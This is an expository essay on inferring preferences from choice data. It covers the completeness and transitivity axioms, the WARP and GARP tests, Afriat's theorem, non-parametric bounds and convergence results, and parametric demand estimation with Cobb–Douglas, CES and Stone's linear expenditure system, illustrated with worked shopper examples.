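# Inferring preferences from choices: testing the axioms, estimating the preferences, and doing both at once

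## Choices, preferences and the axioms that link them

Economists, psychologists and philosophers often infer what people prefer from what they choose. Choice data are records of what someone chose and the options they chose from, such as a shopper's receipts, a commuter's routes or a subject's picks in a laboratory. Machine learning researchers use the same kind of data when they build systems meant to act on people's wishes.

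A researcher can use such data to test whether the choices fit any preference ordering, or to estimate which ordering the person has. The two tasks are easy to confuse because both use the same data and most estimation methods assume that an ordering exists.

### Preference relations and utility

A preference relation compares options two at a time from one person's point of view. Write X ≽ Y for "X is at least as good as Y" in that person's eyes. Strict preference, X ≻ Y, then means that X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not, and indifference, X ∼ Y, means that both hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the two conditions that economists usually impose on such a relation:

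- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.

These are the main preference axioms, and a relation that meets both counts as an ordering.

Real people may well violate completeness or transitivity. Someone may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids of Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, which is different from thinking the two equally bad. An old example against transitivity uses a thousand cups of coffee, the first unsweetened and each of the others holding one more grain of sugar than the cup before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker may be indifferent between every cup and the next, yet clearly prefer the unsweetened cup to the one with 999 grains.

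The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. A collector prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap that she prefers. Starting with A, she trades it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with the same stamp and thirty cents less. The dealer can then repeat the trades. The argument assumes that she will always pay for a preferred swap, whatever trades she has already made, and a critic can deny that. The philosopher Donald Davidson instead compared "preferred to" with "longer than" and argued that we must try to interpret both as transitive, because otherwise we no longer know what the words mean. Anyone who fully accepts Davidson's view will treat a cycle in the data as a sign that the options were misdescribed, and will find it hard to say what a failed test of transitivity could show.

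An ordinal utility function assigns a number u(X) to each option so that u(X) > u(Y) exactly when X ≻ Y. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 5, 0 represent the same preferences over three options. A preference relation must be complete and transitive to be represented this way. With finitely many options, these conditions are also sufficient, because each option can be scored by the number of options it is at least as good as. With infinitely many options, they may not be enough. In Gérard Debreu's example, a person ranks options by one quality and uses a second only to break ties. So for a finite set of options, saying that somebody maximises utility means that they choose what is best under some complete and transitive ordering, and implies nothing about pleasure or how strongly they feel.

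### From choices to preferences

A choice function C describes a person's behaviour. For any menu of options, it returns those the person chooses or, more exactly, has not ruled out. It must return at least one option from every non-empty menu, and it may return several.

The simplest rule for inferring preferences from choices is that X ≽ Y if the person chooses X from some menu that also contains Y. The rule always yields a relation, but that relation need not be an ordering or even fit the choices that produced it. The weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) is a condition on the choices themselves. It requires that if a person chooses X from a menu that contains Y, then whenever she chooses Y from a menu that contains X, she also chooses X.

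Here are the choices of two imaginary people from the same four menus.

| Menu | Ann chooses | Ben chooses |
|---|---|---|
| tea, coffee, juice | tea | tea |
| tea, coffee | tea | coffee |
| tea, juice | tea | tea |
| coffee, juice | coffee | coffee |

Ann obeys WARP, and the simple rule gives her the ordering tea ≻ coffee ≻ juice. Ben violates WARP because he chooses tea over coffee from the full menu, but coffee over tea when those are the only two drinks. The rule therefore gives both tea ≽ coffee and coffee ≽ tea, which together mean indifference, but if Ben were indifferent, he would have ruled out neither drink. No ordering makes all four of his choices exactly the best items on their menus.

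Amartya Sen showed in 1971 that WARP is equivalent to two simpler conditions combined, which he called properties α and β. Property α requires that an option chosen from a large menu still be chosen when other options are removed. Ben violates it because he chooses tea when juice is available but switches to coffee when the juice is removed. People sometimes have good reasons for doing this. Property β concerns ties. If a person chooses both X and Y from a menu, she must choose both or neither when more options are added.

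WARP is stated for two options at a time, but it implies transitivity when Ann also chooses from menus of three. Suppose that her choices have revealed X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, and that she now chooses at least one option from the menu {X, Y, Z}. If she chooses Z, WARP requires her to choose Y too, because she has already chosen Y with Z available. If she chooses Y, she must also choose X for the same reason. X is therefore always among her choices, and since Z was on the menu, this reveals X ≽ Z.

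The proof depends on the three-item menu. Without it, a third person, Cleo, could choose tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, each from a menu of two. No two of these choices conflict, so Cleo satisfies WARP, but together they form a cycle that no ordering allows. Actual records rarely cover every menu, so researchers who test purchases rely on stronger conditions that apply to chains of choices, chiefly the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

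Violations of completeness are harder to detect than violations of transitivity. A choice function must return something from every pair, so the simple rule compares any two options, even when the customer cannot rank them. A gap in her preferences can show only indirectly. Suppose she cannot rank tea against coffee and rules out neither, and the café then adds a better tea. She rejects the plain tea for the better one but still cannot rank either tea against coffee, so coffee stays among her choices. This violates WARP, because she now chooses coffee from a menu where she rejects the plain tea, having chosen both before. An analyst who saw only the violation could not distinguish it from a lapse of attention.

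### Testing an ordering and estimating one

When a person chooses once from each pair of three drinks, there are eight possible patterns of choices. Six match the six ways of ranking three drinks without ties, and the other two are cycles like Cleo's. A test checks whether the observed pattern is one of the six, and an estimate identifies which one it is.

The economist Hal Varian, who in the early 1980s turned the theory of revealed preference into a set of practical methods, divided the work into three questions. The first, consistency, is whether the choices could have come from someone maximising a utility function. The second, recoverability, is what consistent choices reveal about that function. The third, extrapolation, is what the person will choose from a menu that nobody has yet observed. Testing addresses the first question, and estimation addresses the other two.

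Even in a tiny record, consistent choices may not reveal a full ranking or provide evidence for the axioms. Suppose we see somebody choose tea over coffee and tea over juice, and nothing else. The choices are consistent and put tea on top, but they leave the order of coffee and juice open, so we can't forecast a choice between those two. Now suppose we instead see tea chosen over coffee and coffee over juice. We can recover a full ranking and forecast tea over juice. But this forecast assumes transitivity, which the record could not have contradicted, because two choices from two different pairs cannot form a cycle.

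Economists say that a utility function rationalises the data if every observed choice was a best available option according to it. A function that gives every option the same number rationalises any data, including Cleo's cycle, because someone who is indifferent between all the options may choose any of them. A choice function avoids this problem by listing every option the person has not ruled out, but a till receipt lists only what she bought. To get a test that receipts could fail, a researcher has to add an assumption that excludes indifference between all options. For goods in a shop, the usual assumption is that people prefer more to less. If a shopper buys one basket when she could have bought another and had money left over, she could have afforded something better than that other basket, so her purchase reveals a strict preference for the one she bought.

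An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* calls preferences of this kind monotone and pairs them with homothetic preferences. If a person with homothetic preferences is indifferent between two baskets, they are also indifferent between the same two baskets doubled. Both assumptions let a few observations settle many comparisons, though neither provides a formula for utility.

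Researchers use both parametric and non-parametric methods to test the axioms and to estimate preferences. Parametric methods assume a functional form, which is a formula for utility or demand with unknown parameters. They fit the parameters to the data, usually together with an error model that describes how choices scatter around the formula's predictions. Non-parametric methods assume no such formula.

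| | Non-parametric | Parametric |
|---|---|---|
| **Test** | Search a shopper's purchases for violations of GARP. | Fit a demand formula to the purchases, then check whether the fitted parameters obey the restrictions that utility maximisation puts on them. |
| **Estimate** | Given purchases that pass, work out which other baskets the shopper must rank above or below a given one. | Assume that utility is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the quantities bought, and find the weights that fit the purchases best. |

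The non-parametric test and the non-parametric estimate are closely related. By a theorem that Sydney Afriat published in 1967, purchases that satisfy GARP also yield the numbers needed to build a utility function that rationalises them. The purchases typically allow a range of orderings. The parametric estimate usually narrows this range to a single ordering, but much of the extra precision comes from the formula, which fills in comparisons that the shopper never made. The formula also makes the parametric test harder to interpret, because when the fitted parameters break the restrictions, the cause may be either the shopper's choices or the formula.

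### What an estimate is an estimate of

Revealed preference began as a theory of choices, not as a way of estimating anything in a person's mind. Hands's *The Road to Rationalization* traces the theory of consumer choice from the 1870s, when William Stanley Jevons, Léon Walras and Carl Menger took utility to be a quantity of felt pleasure. Economists in the 1930s and 1940s reduced utility to a ranking of better and worse. Paul Samuelson wanted to go further, and in 1938 he proposed to start again from choices alone, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". His central postulate was the consistency condition that economists now call WARP.

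The aim soon shifted. By 1948 Samuelson himself was writing that a buyer's purchases reveal a preference pattern, if there is a consistent pattern to reveal. This already raised the question of how to test whether such a pattern exists, as well as how to estimate it. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that a strengthened axiom, one that follows chains of choices, makes the choice-based theory equivalent to the ordinal utility theory it was supposed to replace. Most economists never gave up the notion of preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they now use the approach to derive orderings from observed choices and to test the preference axioms by looking for violations of the choice axioms. Each change in the theory was meant to tie it more closely to observation, yet Hands finds that its advocates never agreed on exactly what its empirical content was.

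Some of that disagreement persists in two readings of the word "preference". Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, define behaviourism as the view that preferences are only constructs that redescribe behaviour, and mentalism as the view that they are real psychological states, as real as the electrons that physicists postulate. Among recent behaviourists they discuss Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who hold that two economic theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. On that view an estimated utility function only summarises a pattern of choices, so it is correct if it predicts all of them. A mentalist takes the estimate to describe a state that, together with the person's beliefs, produces choices, so the estimate can fit every choice and still be wrong. For example, a man who walks to a café because he wants coffee and believes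 the office has none makes the same observed choice as a man who knows the office has plenty but wants the walk. Dietrich and List side with the mentalists because sciences routinely draw conclusions that go beyond their evidence, as archaeologists do when they infer from broken pots how people lived. They would also accept evidence other than choices, such as what people say. Economists who agree with them can still use revealed preference methods, since one can treat choices as evidence of preferences without holding that preferences consist in choices.

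## Testing the axioms without assuming a form of utility

A non-parametric test of a shopper's purchases needs only the price of every good on each trip and the quantity she bought. The researcher takes her total spending on each trip as her budget. If pₜ is the list of prices on trip t and qₜ is the bundle (basket of goods) she bought, then she spent pₜ·qₜ, the sum of price times quantity over all the goods. The bundle from trip s would have cost her pₜ·qₛ on trip t, and the test consists entirely of comparing such sums.

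### From receipts to GARP

Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, describe the test in three steps, which they credit to Varian:

1. Compare the trips two at a time. If pₜ·qₜ ≥ pₜ·qₛ, the shopper could have afforded qₛ on trip t but bought qₜ, so qₜ is directly revealed preferred to qₛ.
2. Join these comparisons into chains. If qₜ is directly revealed preferred to qₛ, and qₛ to qᵤ, then qₜ is revealed preferred to qᵤ, and so on for chains of any length. Mathematicians call the enlarged relation the transitive closure of the direct one.
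3. Look for contradictions. Whenever qₜ is revealed preferred to qₛ, directly or through a chain, check that qₜ was not strictly cheaper than qₛ on trip s.

Purchases satisfy GARP if they pass the third step. If they fail, then on trip s the shopper could have bought qₜ for less than she spent, even though her purchases imply that she likes qₜ at least as much as the bundle she bought.

The chains in the second step can reveal contradictions that do not appear between any two trips. Suppose a customer buys a kilo each of two fruits at a market stall every day. On Monday apples, pears and plums cost 1, 2 and 3 a kilo, and she buys apples and plums. On Tuesday they cost 3, 1 and 2, and she buys apples and pears. On Wednesday they cost 2, 3 and 1, and she buys pears and plums. The table gives the cost of each day's bundle at each day's prices.

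| | Monday's bundle | Tuesday's bundle | Wednesday's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Monday's prices** | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| **Tuesday's prices** | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| **Wednesday's prices** | 3 | 5 | 4 |

She spends 4 every day. Monday's bundle is directly revealed preferred to Tuesday's, Tuesday's to Wednesday's, and Wednesday's to Monday's. No two days contradict each other, because for any two days, she could afford the other day's bundle on only one of them. But Tuesday's bundle is revealed preferred to Monday's by way of Wednesday's, and Tuesday's bundle cost only 3 on Monday, when she spent 4. Her purchases therefore violate GARP, forming a cycle as Cleo's choices among three drinks did.

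Warshall's algorithm is the usual way to find the chains. It starts from a square table with a 1 wherever the row's bundle is directly revealed preferred to the column's. It then takes each trip k in turn as a possible middle link. If the table has a 1 for t over k and a 1 for k over s, it writes a 1 for t over s. Once every trip has been the middle link, the table has a 1 for every pair connected by a chain. With N trips, this takes on the order of N³ operations, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025). A hundred trips therefore need about a million operations, which an ordinary computer does almost instantly.

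GARP differs from the older axioms in its treatment of ties. *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem* (2026) defines three axioms by the cycles of revealed preference they forbid. WARP forbids two different bundles from each being directly revealed preferred to the other. Houthakker's strong axiom (SARP) forbids cycles of any length unless all the bundles in them are the same. GARP forbids a cycle only if some bundle in it was strictly cheaper than the one the shopper bought instead. The market customer satisfies WARP but violates GARP. Someone who buys two different bundles of equal cost at the same prices violates WARP but satisfies GARP, which allows that she may be indifferent between them. SARP is the right condition for a theory in which every budget has a single best bundle.

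### Afriat's theorem

It is easy to see that a shopper who maximises utility and always wants more must satisfy GARP. If her purchases formed a forbidden cycle, utility could never rise from one bundle to the next along it and would have to fall at least once, so the first bundle would have more utility than itself. Afriat proved the harder converse, that any finite record satisfying GARP could have come from such a shopper. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state his theorem as the equivalence of four conditions:

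- A locally non-satiated preference ordering rationalises the purchases.
- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers uₜ and strictly positive numbers λₜ, one of each for every trip, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·qₛ − pₜ·qₜ) for every pair of trips s and t.
- A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalises the purchases.

An ordering is locally non-satiated if every bundle has a better one arbitrarily close to it. A utility function is concave if the utility of a mixture of two bundles is always at least the corresponding weighted average of their utilities.

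The inequalities in the third condition are the Afriat inequalities. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, derive them by assuming that the shopper maximises a smooth, concave utility function. The graph of a concave function never rises above its tangent planes, so the utility of qₛ is at most the utility of qₜ plus the slope at qₜ times the difference between the bundles. If she buys some of every good, the slope at her chosen bundle is proportional to the prices. The factor of proportionality, λₜ, is the extra utility that one more unit of money would have given her. Substituting λₜpₜ for the slope, and uₜ for the utility of qₜ, gives the Afriat inequalities.

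The theorem also works in the other direction. Once a researcher has found numbers that solve the inequalities, this formula turns them into a utility function:

U(q) = the smallest, over all trips t, of uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·q − pₜ·qₜ)

At the bundle qₜ, the term for trip t equals uₜ, and the Afriat inequalities ensure that no other term is smaller, so U(qₜ) = uₜ. Any bundle q that the shopper could have afforded on trip t cost no more than she spent, so at q the term for trip t is at most uₜ, and so is U(q). Hence qₜ was a best affordable bundle on every trip. U is also continuous, concave and strictly increasing, because it is the minimum of several linear functions that each increase with the quantity of every good.

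GARP makes it possible to find the numbers one trip at a time. The procedure starts with a bundle that no other bundle beats in the revealed ranking, and works down. Each new bundle gets a utility low enough to satisfy the inequalities that earlier bundles impose on it, then a λ large enough to satisfy the inequalities that it imposes on them. A large enough λ always exists because the new bundle is not revealed preferred to any earlier one, so every earlier bundle costs strictly more than the new one at the new trip's prices. Bundles that are revealed preferred to one another through exact ties get the same utility and are added at the same time. Researchers can also use linear programming to solve the whole system, which has 2N unknowns and about N² inequalities.

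We don't need the λs if we only want to test whether the purchases fit an ordering. Demuynck and Hjertstrand give an equivalent condition with one number Vₜ per trip. It requires Vₜ ≥ Vₛ whenever qₛ cost no more than qₜ on trip t, and Vₜ > Vₛ whenever qₛ cost less. These numbers only rank the bundles, and they exist exactly when GARP holds.

### Three shoppers

Three shoppers, A, B and C, each spend 5 on two goods at prices (1, 2), and then 5 again at prices (2, 1).

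| Shopper | First bundle, at prices (1, 2) | Second bundle, at prices (2, 1) | Cost of the second bundle at the first prices | Cost of the first bundle at the second prices | GARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 4 | 4 | violated |
| B | (2.5, 1.25) | (1.25, 2.5) | 6.25 | 6.25 | satisfied |
| C | (5, 0) | (0, 5) | 10 | 10 | satisfied |

On both trips A could have bought her other bundle for 4, so each of her bundles is strictly revealed preferred to the other. The Afriat inequalities therefore have no solution. They require u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂, which together give λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, but both λs must be positive. A violation of one penny would also fail the test, and researchers use separate efficiency indices to measure the size of a violation.

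B and C could never afford one of their bundles when they bought the other, so neither bundle is revealed preferred to the other and GARP holds. For B, the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ + 1.25λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 1.25λ₂. C's are the same with 5 in place of 1.25. Setting all four unknowns to 1 solves both systems. Since B and C faced the same prices and spent the same amounts, Afriat's formula then gives both of them the same utility function, where x and y are the quantities of the two goods:

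U(x, y) = 1 + min(x + 2y − 5, 2x + y − 5)

On the first trip no affordable bundle has x + 2y above 5, so none can have a utility above 1. B's bundle (2.5, 1.25) and C's bundle (5, 0) both have a utility of 1, as does every bundle on the straight line from (5/3, 5/3) to (5, 0). The second trip mirrors the first. So the same ordering rationalises the choices of a shopper who spreads her money over both goods and of another who spends it all on the cheaper one.

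There are many other solutions. For B, u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 2 also work with both λs equal to 1, and so do u₁ = 2 and u₂ = 1. The first pair ranks B's second bundle above her first, and the second pair does the reverse. A researcher who reported whatever function the linear programme returned would therefore be reporting an ordering that the data do not determine, even for the two bundles B bought. Fitting a formula for utility can separate B from C, but only by adding comparisons that their purchases do not contain.

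### Properties that receipts cannot refute

Without local non-satiation or a similar assumption, even A would pass, because a constant utility function would rationalise her purchases. Local non-satiation excludes that function without requiring that more is always better. A had 5 to spend and (2, 1) cost 4, so she could also have afforded the bundles close to it, and one of those must be better than (2, 1).

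The argument needs nearby bundles, which may not exist when goods are sold only in whole units. Dziewulski and colleagues cite a result by Matthew Polisson and John Quah that a utility maximiser can violate GARP when every good comes in whole units, but not when she can also buy a divisible good, even one the researcher does not observe.

By Afriat's theorem, if a finite set of purchases at fixed unit prices fits some locally non-satiated ordering, it also fits a utility function that is continuous, strictly increasing and concave. Such purchases therefore cannot refute these three properties without also ruling out every locally non-satiated ordering.

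Monotonicity is the assumption that more is better. A shopper who never buys liquorice may dislike it, which would violate monotonicity, or may like it a little but find it too expensive. For continuity, suppose a shopper wants as much bread as possible and uses wine only to break ties. Debreu's example in the previous section showed that no utility function represents such preferences. Yet she spends all her money on bread, just as she would if she had a continuous utility function equal to K times the bread plus the wine, for a large enough K.

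Concavity is a less obvious case. For an ordering, it amounts to convexity, which means that if two bundles a and b are each at least as good as q, then so is any mixture of them. To detect a violation, a researcher would need purchases showing that a shopper ranks a and b at least as high as q, and a day when she bought q although the midpoint of a and b was strictly cheaper. At fixed unit prices, the midpoint costs the average of what a and b cost, so at least one of a and b was also strictly cheaper than q. That already violates GARP, so the researcher would reject the ordering without having tested convexity separately.

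This reasoning fails when the price per unit rises with the quantity bought, as it does under some electricity tariffs. The midpoint can then be affordable when neither a nor b is, so choices can fit an ordering but no convex one. Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for choices from such budgets to fit a convex ordering. With finitely many observations, their algorithm needs at most one check for each bundle revealed strictly preferred to another, rather than one for every subset of those bundles. They also show that, even with infinitely many observations, convexity adds no restriction beyond GARP when the set of unaffordable bundles is convex, as it is for ordinary budgets and budgets with bulk discounts.

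So a researcher who works with ordinary receipts can assume concavity without risk of the receipts contradicting it. For the same reason, the receipts provide no evidence for any conclusion that depends on concavity.

### Bounds on preferences and on demand

A researcher can report what all the acceptable utility functions have in common instead of picking one arbitrarily. Varian showed how in 1982. For any bundle, even one the shopper never bought, he uses her purchases to find which bundles she must rank above it and which below. Her indifference curve through that bundle, which joins all the bundles she considers equally good, must run between the two sets.

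For shopper B, the bundle (3, 2) must be better than her first purchase, (2.5, 1.25), because it contains more of both goods. It must therefore also be better than everything else she could have afforded on the first trip. It is also better than any smaller bundle. Only bundles with at least as much of both goods and more of one must be better than (3, 2). Many other comparisons remain undecided. For example, the function U above ranks (5.5, 1) higher than (3, 2), but the product xy, which also rationalises B's purchases, ranks it lower.

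More purchases narrow the gap. Suppose B also buys (2.75, 2.75) at prices (1, 1), when (3, 2) would have cost less. We can now rank this bundle above (3, 2), although it contains less of the first good.

The same method gives forecasts. Suppose that, after the original two trips, B and C each spend 4 at prices (1, 1). Both of B's earlier bundles would cost 3.75, so whatever she buys will be strictly revealed preferred to them. To satisfy GARP, she must therefore buy a bundle she could not have afforded on either earlier trip. The bundles that qualify lie strictly between (3, 1) and (1, 3) and make up half of her budget line. Both of C's earlier bundles would cost 5, more than she has to spend, so her new purchase will not be revealed preferred to either of them. She can therefore split her money in any way and still satisfy GARP. No forecast is possible for A, because her earlier choices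 already violate GARP and no new purchase can change that.

Crawford and De Rock concede that bounds like these can be far apart when there are few observations, which critics take as evidence that the revealed preference approach is not very informative. But Crawford and De Rock point out that more observations can only tighten the bounds, and that the gap closes completely as the observed prices and quantities become dense. They also report that Richard Blundell and colleagues greatly narrowed the bounds by combining them with non-parametric estimates of how purchases change with total spending. These estimates require statistical assumptions that the basic test does not need.

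Even perfectly tight bounds would describe only an ordering. The uₜ and λₜ from the Afriat inequalities cannot be read as amounts of utility, because utility in Varian's method has no natural units, as *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) notes.

### Convergence to the true preference

With enough data of the right kind, the bounds may shrink to a single ordering. Mas-Colell proved in 1978 that this happens for purchases at ordinary prices if demand satisfies certain regularity conditions. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, 2017) prove a more general result for choices between pairs of options, which may be bundles, lotteries or streams of income.

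In their first model an experimenter offers a subject one pair after another, and the subject always picks an option that is at least as good as the other. After each choice the experimenter selects any preference that rationalises the choices so far. Chambers and colleagues ask whether these successive preferences approach the subject's own. Apart from a technical condition on the set of options, they make three main assumptions:

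- The options offered come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and the experimenter eventually offers every pair of the options used.
- The experimenter considers only locally strict preferences. This means that whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options arbitrarily close to x and y of which the first is strictly better.
- The class of preferences under consideration is closed, so that a sequence of preferences in the class cannot converge to one outside it.

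Local strictness excludes indifference over whole regions of options, which could otherwise fit any choice. The class of preferences must also be closed, as an example shows. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1 and the subject prefers larger numbers. Under a rival preference, 0 is as good as 1, but utility falls steeply to a minimum just above 0 and then rises steadily up to 1. If the experimenter never offers 0, every finite set of choices fits a rival preference whose minimum lies below the smallest number offered so far. As the experiment goes on, the minimum moves towards 0 and the rival preferences converge to one that is indifferent between 0 and everything else, so the experimenter never learns where 0 ranks. More generally, for any subject and any growing series of experiments, there are locally strict preferences that fit every observed choice and yet converge to indifference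 even between all options.

Under these assumptions, Chambers and colleagues prove that if some preference in the class rationalises the choices at every stage, such preferences converge to the same limit whichever one the experimenter picks at each stage. If the subject chooses according to a preference in the class, the limit is that preference.

For bundles of goods, a suitable class consists of preferences that always favour more of every good and satisfy a weakened form of transitivity. The weaker condition requires x to be at least as good as w whenever x is at least as good as y, y is strictly better than z, and z is at least as good as w. If full transitivity were required, the class would in general not be closed, so it has to contain some preferences that violate transitivity. The weaker condition also helps to separate estimating a preference from judging the axioms, because the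 experimenter can recover the subject's preference without assuming that it is transitive. If it isn't, the limit won't be either. Completeness is still assumed throughout.

*Recovering utility* (2023) proves a related result for uncertain prospects. The result allows preferences to be only weakly monotone, but it requires the estimated preferences to match the observed choices exactly, so an option the subject did not choose cannot be tied for best.

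Chambers and colleagues' second model allows the subject to make mistakes. The experimenter draws the pairs at random from a distribution that covers all the options and almost never produces a tie. Whenever one option is strictly better, the subject picks it with probability above one half, and the experimenter needs to know nothing else about the errors. The estimate is the preference in the class that contradicts the fewest observed choices. Under the same conditions on the options and the class as before, the probability that this estimate lies within any fixed distance of the true preference tends to one as the number of choices grows.

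The theorem does not specify how many choices are enough. Chambers and colleagues derive a general upper bound on the number needed only for classes of preferences that are not too rich, in a sense borrowed from statistical learning theory. One such class is expected utility, in which people rank lotteries by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their prizes. Suppose there are d prizes, the experimenter draws the lotteries uniformly, and the subject's chance of choosing the better lottery stays above some fixed level greater than one half. Then a number of choices proportional to 1/η raised to the power 8(d − 1) is enough to come within a distance η of the true preference with a given probability. With three prizes, halving the distance multiplies that number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. This is a worst-case guarantee, and an actual experiment may need far fewer choices.

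## Estimating preferences with an assumed form of utility

Researchers rarely observe enough choices to narrow the bounds on a person's preferences to a single ordering. If they assume a formula for utility, they only have to estimate its unknown parameters, and a few dozen purchases may be enough for that. They work out what a person with a utility function of that form would choose, add an error model, and fit the parameters to the observed choices.

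### From a formula to fitted demand

The textbook example is the Cobb–Douglas function. For quantities x and y of two goods, it is

U(x, y) = x^α · y^(1 − α), with α between 0 and 1.

A shopper gets the most utility from her budget m when the last penny spent on either good adds the same amount. One more unit of good 1 adds αU/x, and one more unit of good 2 adds (1 − α)U/y. Dividing each by its price and setting the results equal gives p₁x/p₂y = α/(1 − α). Since she spends m in total, her demands are

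x = αm/p₁ and y = (1 − α)m/p₂.

So she always spends the fraction α of her budget on good 1, and once we know α, we know how she ranks every pair of bundles.

Real shoppers don't spend exactly the same fraction every week. In the error model, the share on trip t is therefore wₜ = α + εₜ, where the error εₜ averages zero. The error may come from a misread price, a whim or a forgotten item, and the model does not distinguish between these causes. Least squares estimates α by minimizing the sum of squared errors, which here gives the average of the observed shares. Maximum likelihood requires a full probability distribution for the errors, and picks the parameters under which the observed purchases would have been most probable. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, the likelihood is highest where the sum of squares is lowest, so both methods give the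 same α. Maximum likelihood also estimates how widely the errors scatter.

The manual for *demandsys*, a command in the statistics program Stata, gives a larger example, using data on one week's food purchases by 4,160 households, sorted into five kinds of food. The Cobb–Douglas fit gives shares of food spending of 40 per cent for meat and other proteins, 24 per cent for fruit and vegetables and 15 per cent for dairy products, each with a standard error below a quarter of a percentage point. Since the five shares must sum to one, the researcher needs to fit only four of them.

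The same steps work for choices from a menu. Suppose a commuter's utility for a route is −(a × minutes + b × fare) plus random noise. The distribution assumed for the noise determines the likelihood, as *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) explains. The researcher then looks for the a and b that make the commuter's actual choices most probable, and the ratio a/b is the extra fare she would pay to save a minute. The tutorial's models replace the linear formula with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, so that the estimated utility can curve where the data support it. Most of these models still assume that a utility function exists.

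### What Cobb–Douglas and CES rule out

Under Cobb–Douglas utility, budget shares do not depend on prices or income. When bread gets more expensive, a shopper buys just enough less of it to keep her spending on it the same, and buys as much of everything else as before. When her budget doubles, she buys twice as much of everything. The form therefore rules out necessities, which take a smaller share of the budget as people get richer, and luxuries, which take a larger one. Stata includes it mainly for teaching.

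A second parameter allows shares to respond to prices. The CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution, is

U(x, y) = (a·x^ρ + (1 − a)·y^ρ)^(1/ρ), with a between 0 and 1, and ρ below 1 but not 0.

The weight a measures how much good 1 counts relative to good 2. The exponent ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how readily the shopper swaps one good for the other. If the price of good 1 rises by 1 per cent relative to that of good 2, the ratio x/y falls by about σ per cent. The share of good 1 is

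w = a^σ·p₁^(1 − σ) / (a^σ·p₁^(1 − σ) + (1 − a)^σ·p₂^(1 − σ)).

As σ approaches 1, this share approaches a, and the shopper behaves as Cobb–Douglas utility implies. As σ approaches 0, she buys the goods in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. As σ grows without limit, the goods become perfect substitutes and she buys only the one that gives her more utility per dollar.

CES preferences are still homothetic, so rich and poor shoppers divide their budgets in the same way. With more than two goods, σ must also be the same for every pair, so petrol must be as good a substitute for butter as margarine is. Economists looked for a version with a different constant for each pair. According to *Consumer preferences and demand systems* (Barnett and Serletis, 2008), that search ended in 1962, when Hirofumi Uzawa proved that constant elasticities cannot take arbitrary values for different pairs.

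Both forms are consistent with utility maximisation at every combination of prices and income. Any values the researcher estimates for α, or for a and σ, imply a complete and transitive ordering.

### Fitting the three shoppers

Shoppers A, B and C each spent 5 at prices (1, 2) and 5 at prices (2, 1). We can fit Cobb–Douglas utility to their purchases just by averaging the shares of their budgets they spent on good 1.

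| Shopper | Share of good 1, first trip | Share of good 1, second trip | Estimate of α | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3, +0.3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5, −0.5 |

All three estimates are 0.5, so all three shoppers get the same fitted ordering, which ranks bundles by the product xy. This ordering is complete and transitive, even though shopper A's choices violated GARP. The function fits shopper C's choices worst, although they satisfied GARP. It gives both of C's purchases a utility of 0, the lowest possible, because each contains none of one good.

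The CES form still fits B exactly, with σ = 1, and now also fits C exactly, in the limiting case of perfect substitutes with a = 0.5. It cannot fit A, whose share of good 1 rose from 0.2 to 0.8 when that good's relative price quadrupled. The largest rise a CES function allows for that price change is from 1/3 to 2/3, in the limit where σ is 0. In the best fit, A therefore wants the two goods in equal quantities, and the residuals are about 0.13 in size.

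### Flexible forms

The British economist Richard Stone took an early step beyond Cobb–Douglas in 1954 with the linear expenditure system. In his system, a household first buys a committed quantity μᵢ of each good, often interpreted as what it needs for subsistence, and then divides the rest of its money in fixed proportions βᵢ:

pᵢqᵢ = pᵢμᵢ + βᵢ(m − Σⱼ pⱼμⱼ).

Shares can now vary with income and prices, but the assumed form still restricts how they vary. In the Stata manual's example, which fits this system to the 4,160 households and allows for household size, the predicted quantity of fruit and vegetables falls from 22.6 to 20.2 as the number of children rises from one to three. The manual suggests this may be because the model omits something relevant about the households or is too rigid.

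Stone's system is rigid partly because it assumes that the extra utility from one good does not depend on how much of the others the household has. In *The Almost Ideal Demand System* (1983), Blanciforti and Green explained that this makes a good's price elasticity roughly proportional to its spending elasticity. These elasticities are the percentage changes in the quantity bought when the good's price or total spending rises by 1 per cent. When they fitted Stone's system to American food purchases from 1948 to 1978, the price elasticities were about 70 per cent as large as the spending elasticities. This regularity came from the formula, and it disappeared when they fitted a less restrictive one.

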